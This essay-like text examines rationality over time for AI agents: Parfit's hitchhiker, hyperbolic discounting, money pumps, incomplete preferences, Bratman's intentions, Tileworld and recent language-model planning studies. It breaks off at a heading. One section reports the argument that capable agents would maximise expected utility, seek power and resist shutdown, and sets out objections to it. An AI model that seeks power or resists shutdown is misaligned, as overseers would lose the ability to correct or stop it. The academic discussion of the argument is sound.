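Acting against a present preference looks more attractive when the plan to do so affects what other people do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that he never does what will be worse for him and can't lie convincingly. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight. When a stranger stops, Parfit promises a large reward for a lift home, where he can pay it. The stranger realises that Parfit won't pay once he is home, because paying will then be worse for him, and drives off.

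Suppose rescue is worth 100, the reward costs 10, and the driver judges people correctly nine times in ten. Someone who would pay gets 0.9 × 90, or 81, on average. Someone who wouldn't pay gets a lift only when the driver misjudges them, so they average 0.1 × 100, or 10. Yet once home, anyone gets 100 if they keep their money and 90 if they pay.

Parfit judges the act, so he thinks it can be rational to turn oneself into a person who will pay, even though the payment would still be irrational. He defends this with a case from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational so that a robber's threats will not work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. A sophisticated agent can accept this view and still get home if it can bind itself to pay, for example by giving the driver something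 valuable as security.

Others judge the policy and conclude that the traveller should pay. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to lose it, acting on it can't be irrational. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) holds that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. The driver is predicting that procedure, so a procedure that outputs "pay" gets the agent home. An agent of this kind has to reject Decision-Tree Separability. The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* argues this for "updateless" agents, which keep to the policy that looked best before they learned where they were.

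People disagree about whether the value of being disposed to pay gives the payment itself any value. Those who judge the act point out that the driver has already decided. Those who judge the policy answer that the driver leaves agents who reason this way in the desert. That answer matters to a developer because another party may be able to read an agent's instructions or test a copy of it before dealing with it. A developer who expects this should choose an agent that pays. The payment itself still fails the momentary standard, unless the agent cares about keeping its promises.

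### Preferences that reverse as time passes

Sometimes nothing has to happen for an agent's priorities to change except that a reward gets closer. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces this pattern. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a reward by 1 + κ × the delay, where κ measures impatience. If κ is 0.2 per day, the values are as follows:

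| Reward | Value 30 days earlier | Value when the $100 is due |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 ÷ 7 = 14.3 | 100 |
| $110 a day later | 110 ÷ 7.2 = 15.3 | 110 ÷ 1.2 = 91.7 |

Geometric discounting multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth 1.045 times as much as the earlier one no matter how far away both are, so the preference never reverses.

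Lattimore and Hutter work out which kinds of discounting avoid reversals for an artificial agent. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and always follows the plan with the highest discounted total. Let *d*(*k*, *t*) be the weight that the agent gives at step *k* to a reward at step *t*. The agent is time-consistent if there is no environment in which the change in its weights would make it change its plan. They prove that this is so exactly when, for each step *k*, there is a number α(*k*) such that

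*d*(*k*, *t*) = α(*k*) × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* ≥ *k*

The weights may all shrink or grow together, but the ratio between any two of them must stay the same. Suppose that at step 1 the agent gives a reward at step 5 twice the weight of a reward at step 6. It is then indifferent between a reward of 0.4 at step 5 and one of 0.8 at step 6. If the ratio has changed by step 4, it will prefer one of the two. A slight change to the rewards can then make the agent plan at step 1 to take one reward and choose the other at step 4.

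If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting is time-consistent, as the economist Robert Strotz had shown in 1955 for a similar model. An agent that always counts only the present reward and the next one is therefore time-inconsistent. But an agent's weights may also depend on its age. For example, an agent that values every reward equally up to step 100 and ignores everything after that is time-consistent.

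That short-sighted agent can do as badly as possible. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, it can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. Collecting at the next step always looks better than collecting now, so the agent waits forever and gets nothing. A geometric discounter with a factor of 0.9 would collect at the third step. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think it rarely causes them serious trouble, presumably because few games keep rewarding players for waiting.

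Each delay passes the momentary standard if the agent expects to collect at the next step. An agent that knows how it discounts shouldn't expect that. It can instead treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a policy that no single self would gain by deviating from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one such policy always exists in their setting. Here there are two, since the agent can be ready to collect at every odd-numbered step or at every even-numbered one. The even-numbered steps are better because the agent then gets 2/3 at the second step instead of 1/2 at the first.

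They also prove that an inconsistent agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different steps, so slight inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, can cause only a small loss. If the agent is fully time-consistent, choosing afresh at every step is worth exactly as much as following the best initial plan, so the momentary standard and the policy version agree about its choices. These results concern agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards in a known environment, and experiments are needed to find out whether a language-model agent resembles one.

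### Money pumps

Agents can also lose when their preferences never change. In an example from 1955 that Gustafsson retells, a dean offers a candidate three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 each time to change to C, then to B, then back to A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free.

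The candidate can avoid a simple version of the pump by looking ahead. Suppose only the last trade costs money, and A-minus is contract A less $20. The candidate can see that accepting B will lead to A-minus. They prefer C to A-minus, so they take C and stop trading, having paid nothing.

But Gustafsson describes another series, devised with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the candidate pays because they think ahead. The dean first offers to end the discussion for $20, which would leave the candidate with A-minus. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if they refuse again, a last choice between C and A. The candidate would take C at that last choice. Since they prefer B to C, they would accept B before reaching it, and since they prefer A-minus to B, they pay the $20 at the start. They could have kept A by refusing every offer.

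Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma helps less here than it did with the Dutch book. As Gustafsson points out, the two prisoners want different things, whereas the candidate's preferences are the same at every stage. Rabinowicz was more doubtful about what such losses prove. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), he constructed an earlier pump that works on agents with foresight because the exploiter keeps repeating refused offers, and he questioned whether exploitability must be a sign of irrationality.

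Gustafsson blames the candidate's cyclic preferences, which are present at every moment and so violate a synchronic norm. He does not use money pumps to support norms on whole sequences. He also defends his Principle of Rational Decomposition, which holds that if an agent's credences and preferences are in order but its sequence of choices is irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational. He argues that agents act only at particular moments, so a norm that ruled out a sequence without ruling out anything in it would never steer an agent away from that sequence. If he is right, an assessor who condemns a run must be able to point to a bad output or to something wrong with the agent's beliefs or preferences.

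### The self-torturer

A puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) looks like a counterexample to that principle. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every move looks like an improvement. At the highest settings, though, he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0.

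Gustafsson answers that the man's preferences are cyclic: the man prefers each setting to the one before, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. If money pumps show that cyclic preferences are irrational, then the man is irrational before he makes his first move, and his case is not a counterexample to the principle.

Gustafsson's discussion of sugar in coffee also casts doubt on the claim that neighbouring settings feel the same. Someone may be unable to tell one lump from two, or two from three, but still be able to tell one from three. They can then distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because only the coffee with one lump tastes different from the coffee with three. Similarly, the man could compare each new setting with how he felt at 0 instead of with last week's setting.

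In a 2012 article, Tenenbaum and the philosopher Diana Raffman accept the man's preferences between neighbouring settings. But the man also has a vague aim, to live reasonably free of pain, which no single move defeats. He may act on his preference at many of the settings, but rationality requires him to stop somewhere before he has defeated that aim. As with the writer's coffee breaks, he can fail to do so without any particular move being the mistake, which contradicts the Principle of Rational Decomposition.

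The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou also thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational. In *Choosing Well* (2023), she points out that people sort options into categories such as good, acceptable and terrible, as well as ranking them against each other. The man can't find a best setting, because each one is worse than the next and the last is worse than the first. But he can see that some settings would be acceptable and others terrible, and it is irrational to end up with a terrible one when an acceptable one was available.

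A software agent could get into the same trouble by adding small features to the report program, each of which makes it 2 milliseconds slower. Nobody would notice one such delay, but a thousand add up to two seconds. If the agent has recorded the program's original speed, it can compare each version with the original, and an assessor can fault it for failing to do so at a particular step. Andreou's answer is the easiest to apply when there is no such record, or when the user only asked for a program that feels quick, because the assessor only has to decide whether the finished program is unacceptably slow and whether the agent could have stopped at an acceptable version.

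### When the agent ranks neither option higher

The library run resembles a money pump, except that no one profits from the agent's losses. Suppose the agent treats every weight for speed between 0.3 and 0.7 as open, and prefers one program to another only if it is better under all of those weights. Each rewrite still loses 1 point.

| Program | Value if speed has weight 0.3 | Value if speed has weight 0.7 |
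|---|---|---|
| A: Alder, never rewritten | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| B: Birch, after one rewrite | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| A-minus: Alder, after two rewrites | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them, so its preferences are incomplete. A small improvement to B shows that the agent isn't simply indifferent. An indifferent agent would then choose B, but this agent still has no preference after 0.1 is added to both of B's values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) uses this test to distinguish hard choices from ties.

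An agent with these preferences can switch from A to B, then from B to A-minus, without ever acting against a preference, yet end up worse off on every weighting than if it had kept A. Hedden's version of the game show with two holidays works the same way because, as Doody notes, the contestant's preferences are incomplete rather than changing.

Foresight is one remedy. At the first choice, the agent can't rule out that changing to Birch will end in A-minus. Neither possible result is better than A and one is worse, so Gustafsson concludes that the agent should keep A, even if it is certain that it would stop at Birch. The agent's preferences don't forbid A-minus at the second choice, so when the agent ends up with A-minus, Gustafsson blames the first choice. And whether the first choice was rational can't depend on what the agent does later. His conclusion seems too strict, because an agent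 that is certain to stop at Birch takes no risk by changing.

Nor does foresight work against every series of offers. Gustafsson gives a longer one, in which an agent that has A can accept one of these in turn or carry on:

1. A-minus.
2. A-minus-minus, which is worse again.
3. B.
4. A final choice between A and B-minus, a worse version of B.

The agent might pick either A or B-minus at the end, so it would accept B at the third offer to avoid B-minus. At the second offer, it would then choose between A-minus-minus and B, and might pick either. So it accepts A-minus at the start to avoid A-minus-minus, although it could have had A by continuing to the end and choosing it there.

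Another remedy, which Elliott Thornley proposes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), is that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than something it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B would refuse A-minus. In the longer series, an agent that has turned down B can't choose B-minus at the end, so it knows that continuing will lead to A. Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows what offers are coming, and it can work backwards from the last one. Such an agent continues past an offer only if continuing can lead to something no worse than what it is turning down, so it will always have an option the rule allows.

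Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally develops a related rule. It builds on a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which holds that rationality does not require complete preferences. Petersen's rule is meant to protect an agent from foreseeable losses without gradually making its incomplete preferences complete. One reader objected in a comment that the rule only moves this change to the very beginning, when the agent settles on a plan.

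Gustafsson objects to rules of this kind because he regards an option already turned down as a sunk cost. He accepts that an agent may stick to its plan when it has no preference against doing so, but he can't see what would be irrational about departing from it. The rule also requires the agent to remember what it gave up. If compaction removes the record that the agent once had a working Alder module, the agent can't know that A-minus is worse than something it gave up.

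The last remedy is to complete the preferences by settling on a single weight. At a weight of 0.5, for example, no rewrite is worth making, so the agent stays with Alder. Any other fixed weight would also keep it from cycling, since A-minus is worse than A at every weight. But the agent then decides something the user left open. Wang argues that agents designed as optimisers routinely do this. If a system turns several goals into one score, it always gets a definite answer, so it can't identify the choices that are hard because neither option is better. An agent that quietly settled on 0.5 would avoid the rewrites but would have no reason to ask the user which goal mattered more.

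An agent can use any of these remedies without failing the momentary standard. Foresight depends only on its present predictions, and a fixed weight is part of its present state. The rule about past choices breaks ties between options that the agent doesn't rank, so following it is never a fault. A defender of the momentary standard can't criticise an agent for breaking the rule, however, unless the agent has adopted it and still accepts it. An agent that changes from B to A-minus has picked between two options when it preferred neither. The pattern version counts that change against the run, because the agent could have kept something better. A developer choosing a policy has a good reason to include the rule, since it prevents the loss without forcing the agent to rank the options.

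### Whether capable agents will maximise expected utility

Some predictions about advanced AI also draw on money pumps. The argument is that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes follow a worse strategy than it could have. A sufficiently capable agent would not do this, so it will maximise expected utility. Writers on AI safety often then argue that such an agent would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

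Thornley denies that any theorem supports the first step. In the most often cited theorem, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the pattern of maximising expected utility if and only if they meet four conditions, including completeness. That theorem isn't about losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments are, but they restrict an agent's credences, not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding bad strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

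That leaves Gustafsson's money pumps for all four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (mixing two options with the same third option should not change which is better). He admits that the one for continuity is only almost a money pump. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and his argument for completeness assumes Decision-Tree Separability, a principle that an agent following Thornley's rule violates. Gustafsson could still be right that rationality requires this principle. But a prediction about AI depends on a different claim, that capable agents will obey it. They don't need to obey it to avoid losses, because following Thornley's rule also protects them.

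The philosopher Adam Bales criticises the argument more broadly. According to a summary by Riley Harris, he rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of an agent that does maximise it. The last claim fails easily if an agent's utility can depend on anything. If we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history of the library run, with its three pointless rewrites, and 0 to every other history, the agent in that run maximised utility perfectly. Gustafsson would exclude this by counting two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. That gives the theory some content, but the predictions then depend on a view about what it is rational to care about, which capable machines may not share.

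These objections show that the conclusion doesn't follow from the argument, but it may still be true. Developers train many agents to raise a single score, which may push the agents towards complete preferences whether or not anyone tries to exploit them. An agent with incomplete preferences may also be hard to recognise. If it trades Alder for Birch and then refuses to trade Birch for a worse version of Alder, it behaves just like an agent that preferred Birch all along.

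An assessor can test whether the agent was indifferent between the programs or unable to rank them by making one program slightly better and restarting copies of the run from before the first choice. If the agent was indifferent, nearly all the copies should choose the improved program. If it could not rank the two, the small improvement should change little, and the assessor would have evidence of a capable agent that avoids losses without maximising any one measure of value.

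## Judging plans and their revision

When the library agent chooses Alder at step 3, it also settles what it will do for the next five steps, so it writes the module without comparing the libraries again at every line. An assessor can therefore judge not only the choice but also whether the agent was right to stick with it from step 4 to step 8 and to reconsider it at step 9.

### Intentions as commitments

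The best-known account of plans is in the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. As Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Bratman holds that decision-makers have intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An intention is a commitment to act in a certain way, possibly at a set time. An agent can want to use both Alder and Birch, but it can't sensibly intend to build the same module with each.

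Cariani's example is someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend and intends to cook pasta on Saturday. That intention puts pressure on them to get the ingredients, which raises the question of where to shop and leads to a new intention. It also lets them ignore irrelevant options, such as visiting music shops. The plan is partial. They intend to buy cheese but have not decided how many grams, and it doesn't matter whether the pasta or the oil goes into the trolley first.

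Bratman gives intentions this role because people have limited time and attention. Someone who constantly reconsidered every option would never finish even a routine task like shopping. Settled intentions reduce the options to a manageable number. Cariani accepts that an agent able to deliberate without using up time or attention would not need intentions for this purpose.

Agents still have to change their commitments sometimes. Cariani imagines holding train tickets and a hotel booking for a trip to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. Thinking again about the trip is reconsideration, and changing it as a result is revision. A log of actions shows revisions but often not reconsideration, because an agent that reconsiders its plan and keeps it carries on as before.

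People usually keep their plans without considering whether to revise them. Bratman holds that this is rational if it comes from reasonable general habits of reconsideration, and he judges those habits broadly by their consequences. His view is close to the policy version of the episode standard. An agent that kept its plan can count as rational even if reconsidering would have helped on that occasion.

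### Whether a plan can justify itself

A familiar objection to accounts like Bratman's is that a plan cannot create reasons for itself. Suppose speed deserves a weight of 0.3, so that a program built on Alder is worth 5.8 and one built on Birch is worth 8.2. The agent misjudges the libraries and forms the intention to use Alder. If that intention were a reason worth 3 points, Alder would now be worth 8.8 and be the better choice. The agent would have turned a mistake into the right decision just by making it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

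Bratman answers that an intention is what he calls a framework reason, which affects which options the agent considers without adding to the value of any of them. Alder is still worth 5.8, but an agent with a settled plan does not compare it with Birch. This avoids the absurd arithmetic, though something still has to justify ignoring Birch. Bratman can defend the habit of not reconsidering, since an agent that kept reopening settled questions would do worse on average.

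A defender of the momentary standard can reply that a good habit may produce a bad act. That reply is strongest when the agent notices, without effort, that Birch is worth 2.4 points more. Keeping to Alder would then save it no deliberation, because it already knows that Birch is better. But the defender has not identified any earlier output where the agent should have acted differently.

### The time-slice account

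Hedden rejects diachronic norms, so on his time-slice account a past plan matters only through facts about the agent's present situation. Those facts explain much of the stability that Bratman wants plans to have.

One such fact is that a recorded plan is evidence, which the agent should treat like a colleague's testimony.

Carrying out a plan also changes the value of switching to another. Suppose speed deserves a weight of 0.45, which makes an Alder program worth 6.7 and a Birch program worth 7.3. At step 3 the agent should choose Birch. But if it has chosen Alder and written the module, rewriting it in Birch would take 1 point off Birch's score, leaving 6.3, so at step 9 the agent should stay with Alder. This is because the Alder module already exists and the Birch module doesn't; the five steps already taken are irrelevant.

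Finally, deliberating again takes time and computing. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that another comparison would reveal a better library, with an average gain of 3 points after allowing for the work of rewriting. The expected gain from the comparison is 0.3 points. If the time and computing it requires are worth 0.5 points, the agent should not reopen the question, even though it might have found a better library.

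These considerations don't apply when the options are equally good, the agent has not started work and thinking takes little compute. An agent might pick Alder by a coin toss at step 3, Birch at step 4 and Alder at step 5, without writing any code. If it can read its earlier picks, it has evidence that it will keep switching, and so a present reason to stop. If compaction has removed them, nothing is wrong with any of the picks on the time-slice account, but Bratman can still criticise the habit that produced them.

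### Filling in a plan

The philosopher Justin Snedegar has challenged Time-Slice Rationality by pointing to the need to fill in plans. Partial plans are useful because an agent can leave the details until it knows more, but it has to settle them eventually.

Suppose the library agent plans to test the program on the user's server before it finishes, but doesn't decide when. It can reasonably postpone the test at step 10, and again at steps 15 and 20. If it then announces that the program is ready without having run the test, it has not carried out its plan, even though at most steps its intention to run the test was compatible with doing something else first.

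A defender of the momentary standard can place the fault at the agent's last opportunity to act. An agent that intends to run a test, and believes it must do so now or never, is incoherent if it doesn't run it. This works well at step 26, when only the final message remains. It works less well if the agent can't tell when its last opportunity will come, perhaps because the user may end the session at any time. The defender then has to say, as with the writer's coffee breaks, that some particular delay was the first to do more harm than good, and an assessor would need exact figures to identify that delay.

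The pattern version requires only that the agent run the test at some point between writing the module and reporting success. An assessor can check this from a log without knowing the agent's estimate of the risk at every step. A developer can also make the momentary standard easier to apply by giving the agent a deadline, such as "test before the first message that says the program is ready".

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

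In 1988, Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack turned his theory into a design for a software agent that makes plans. The agent stores beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a library of plans it can carry out. The design became known as IRMA, and computer scientists call agents of this kind belief-desire-intention agents.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, set out the basic loop of such an agent:

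1. Observe the environment and update beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the current intentions.
3. If so, generate options, choose among them and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next action in the plan and start again.

An agent that never reconsiders at the second stage will keep following its plan even when the plan has become pointless, and one that always reconsiders will spend its time deliberating.

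IRMA handles this with a filter. By default, the filter removes options that conflict with existing intentions, so the agent never deliberates about them. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some of them through. The agent then compares these options with what it already intends before deciding whether to change its plan.

As Cariani points out, the override has to take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. It must therefore be a rough guide, because if it always predicted the result of deliberation correctly, the agent would have no need to deliberate. So even a well-designed agent will sometimes reopen a question unnecessarily and sometimes miss a better option, and neither alone shows that its reconsideration policy was poor.

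### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers have compared reconsideration policies mainly in Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in 1990. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes and avoiding obstacles. Each hole has a point value, and holes appear and disappear as the agent works. Pollack and Ringuette meant Tileworld as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

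One of their agents chose holes by what they called likely value. This is the hole's score divided by the agent's distance from the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs:

LV(*h*) = score(*h*) ÷ (dist(*a*, *h*) + Σ 2 × dist(*h*, *t*))

Suppose a hole is worth 12 points and is 4 squares from the agent, with tiles 1 and 3 squares from the hole. Its likely value is 12 ÷ (4 + 2 + 6), or 1. Then a second hole appears, worth 20 points but 10 squares from the agent, with two tiles each 5 squares from it. Its likely value is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67, so the agent should stay with the first hole.

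The override in that design compared only points. It made the agent reconsider its plan whenever a new hole was worth more than the current one by some margin *v*. With a margin of 5, the 20-point hole would trigger deliberation, and the agent would then keep its original plan. Deliberating would take a little time, but a rule that checked every distance first would have taken about as long.

Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simpler Tileworld with a clock instead of an override. According to Cariani, it compared cautious agents, which reconsidered at every tick, with agents that reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks and bold agents that reconsidered only after filling the current hole. Bold agents did better in a slowly changing world because they wasted no time deliberating, while cautious agents did best in a very fast-changing one.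 Cariani would rather call the bold agents stubborn, since changing one's plans can be bolder than keeping them.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complex version of the simulation. Agents had to maintain their fuel supply and could build stockpiles as well as fill holes. They earned extra points for tiles whose shape matched the hole, and burned fuel faster when they carried more tiles. These additions gave the agents more to deliberate about, because some ways of reaching the same goal were now better than others.

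Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change. For each combination she ran 51 trials of 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time an agent takes to move one square. The most committed agent rarely reconsidered before completing its plan, and the least committed agent stopped to think about every change it perceived.

The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at every rate except the slowest and the fastest. The *t*-statistic, which compares the difference with the variation between trials, was 1.1 in the slowest world, rose to 7.0 at an intermediate rate and fell to 0.7 in the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because agents could sometimes complete every task whatever their policy. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

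Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. As the world speeds up, an agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them becomes more valuable. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement.

Pollack's results support Kinny and Georgeff's general finding that commitment can improve performance. They don't reproduce the advantage that Cariani reports for cautious agents in very fast worlds, since commitment never had a negative value within the range she tested. The difference may be due to the agents' policies, since Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents ignored everything until they had finished their current plan, whereas a filtering agent can still consider an unusually important option.

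The library run is at the slow end of this range because nothing relevant changes after step 2. Reconsidering in a static world can still help an agent that deliberated badly the first time. But an agent that has compared the libraries carefully has little to gain from comparing them again, and even less from doing so three times.

### When deliberation is worth its cost

Both Tileworld studies gave each agent a fixed policy. Schut and Wooldridge wanted an agent to choose for itself as conditions changed, so they treated deliberation as one more action that the agent could take. The default is the next action in the current plan. The estimated value of deliberating is

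benefit of the action it would lead to, compared with the default − cost of the time it takes

The agent deliberates if this is positive and otherwise acts. Schut and Wooldridge report that such an agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. However, they gave it an important advantage by assuming that it knew the probabilities governing how its environment changed and that these probabilities stayed constant. A software agent working for a new user usually has no such knowledge.

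They also say the reconsideration test is meant to have the agent deliberate only when doing so will change its intentions. That is a poor standard for an assessor to apply afterwards. If there was a one in ten chance of finding a serious fault in the plan, checking may have been worthwhile even though the agent found nothing. An assessor should use the probabilities the agent had before it checked.

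A later model by Schut and colleagues, which Cariani discusses, replaces the calculation with a simple comparison. The agent divides its average distance from places on the grid by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It carries on if the result is greater than its distance from the hole it intends to fill. If the average distance is 8 and the intended hole is 5 squares away, the agent carries on after one new hole (8/1 = 8) but reconsiders after four (8/4 = 2).

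Cariani objects that many quantities matter besides these two. A nearby hole with a very high score is worth a detour even if it's the only new one. He also doubts that the comparison counts as reasoning about reasoning, since the agent is just running a basic test on its environment.

### Cariani's account

Cariani first considers an override that lets an option through whenever it is sufficiently more desirable than the current plan. This would work for any task, but the agent would have to work out how desirable the option is overall, which is the purpose of deliberation. The override would take nearly as much effort as the deliberation it was meant to spare the agent.

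His proposal uses the separate factors that determine desirability, such as a hole's score or its distance, and only those the agent already knows or can reliably estimate at little cost. Let *d* be one such factor and τ the threshold for it. An option *o* gets through if, for at least one factor,

*d*(*o*) − *d*(current plan) > τ

Each factor has its own threshold, so an agent might ignore a hole worth two more points but consider one that is two squares closer. The override does not use factors the agent would have to investigate, although they may matter once deliberation begins.

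Cariani compares an option only with an intention that answers the same question. A faster library competes with Alder as an answer to "which library should I use?", but not with the intention to test the program on the user's server. If the agent has not yet settled a question, the override does not apply to the options for answering it, and the agent considers them when it fills in the plan.

Applying the rule to the library run reveals a problem. Birch scores 6 points more than Alder for looks, and Alder scores 6 more than Birch for speed. If the thresholds for looks and speed are both below 6, the library that the agent is not using will always qualify. Cariani introduces the rule as a response to new prospects, but his formal definition doesn't require the option to be new. An agent following the definition would keep reopening a comparison it had already made. An agent with stable priorities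 would only waste some thought, but the library agent would keep switching.

Restricting the rule to options that have appeared or changed since the last deliberation would solve this. Nothing about either library changes after step 2, so the restricted rule would have prevented all three switches. But it would also miss an option that was slightly better on every factor and clearly better overall. Cariani accepts that an override will be imperfect and calls for simulations comparing his proposal with the alternatives.

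### How often language models should plan

A language-model agent can keep a plan by writing it in its context. In *Learning When to Plan* (2026), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues tested how often an agent should write a new one. They used Crafter, a survival game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft, and a game in which the agent searches for a target in a network it can only partly see. The agents played both games through text.

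The researchers first tested Llama-3.3-70B without further training, instructing it to plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never. In both games it did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. With instructions alone, it was hard to get models to decide for themselves when to plan. Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan always or never.

Training worked better. The researchers trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for progress in Crafter. These are the average rewards:

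| Model | Never plans | Plans every 4 steps | Always plans | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no further training | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.349 | |
| 8B, examples only | 0.286 | | | 0.343 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | | | 0.210 |
| 8B, examples then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | | | 0.387 |

The best small agent wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 11,500 for the large model when it planned every four steps and 38,800 when it planned at every step. Letting a model decide when to plan was harmful without the examples, so an agent benefits from being free to reconsider only if it has learned when to do so.

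Paglieri and colleagues suggest that constant replanning makes behaviour unstable. In the network game, they counted how often an agent returned to the place it had been two moves earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, although agents that never planned also did it often. This backtracking resembles the library run, but the comparison doesn't isolate changes of mind, because planning at every step also fills the context with text, which can itself make a model perform worse. Intermediate planning wasn't always best, either. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the network game with little or no planning, perhaps because the game was too easy to need it.

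The researchers also used another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the trained agents' plans. A new plan counted as justified if the agent had completed the old one or if something unexpected had happened, such as a new threat or a shortage of food. After both stages of training, the agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and justifiably replaced another 41 per cent, compared with 16 and 35 per cent after training on examples alone. The agent may have followed some of the remaining plans for longer than 15 steps, so they can't all be counted as unjustified changes of mind.

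### How far ahead to commit

An agent also has to decide how much of its plan to fill in before it acts. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared conservative agents, which planned only as far as their observations supported, with aggressive agents, which guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. The aggressive agents replanned only when the environment rejected an action.

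In one task, the agent had to reach a coin in one of nine rooms. It knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected. The researchers created 100 of these problems. In one condition, they gave the aggressive agents statistics about the layouts, for example that one room was directly west of another 83 per cent of the time. The table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, followed by the average number of calls to the model, for agents that wrote their plans directly. These agents solved 99 or 100 per cent of the problems in every condition.

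| Model | Conservative | Aggressive, no statistics | Aggressive, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 / 4.23 | 3.10 / 4.09 | 1.47 / 2.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 / 4.43 | 2.69 / 3.68 | 1.51 / 2.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 / 4.45 | 2.61 / 3.61 | 1.62 / 2.62 |

Which policy is better depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. With statistics, the aggressive DeepSeek agent saved 1.76 calls per problem and failed 1.44 more times, so its policy was better if a failure was less bad than making about 1.2 extra calls. Without statistics, it saved only 0.14 calls and failed 3.07 more times, so a failure would have had to be less than a twentieth as bad as an extra call. Trying a locked door may do that little harm, but deleting a user's file does more.

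The pattern was similar when these agents did a household task that required finding an object and moving it to another room. DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.33 failures and 5.69 calls when conservative, and 2.83 failures and 3.81 calls when aggressive. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.14 failures and 5.89 calls when conservative, and 2.67 failures and 3.67 calls when aggressive.

Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the same problems they used in the test, so the aggressive agents had perfectly accurate information about how common each connection was. The conservative agents never received this information, so the comparison combines the effect of committing to a longer plan with the effect of having that information.

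A compromise policy began aggressively and became conservative after a certain number of failures. Under this policy, DeepSeek-Flash with statistics averaged 1.01 failures and 2.71 calls. The agent had this condition for switching before it began, and an assessor can check whether it was met.

Some agents in the study translated the problem into a formal description, and a separate program worked out a plan from it. DeepSeek-Flash's conservative version failed 1.59 times per problem in the room task, and 1.52 of those failures came from giving the wrong location for the agent, usually because the model had copied the starting location instead of updating it. Gemini-3-Flash's aggressive version contradicted facts it already knew 0.47 times per problem without statistics and 0.79 times with them. It sometimes reasserted a likely connection after observing that the connection wasn't there. Such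 an agent fails even the momentary standard, because the evidence against its plan is in its context when it plans.

### Plans without their reasons

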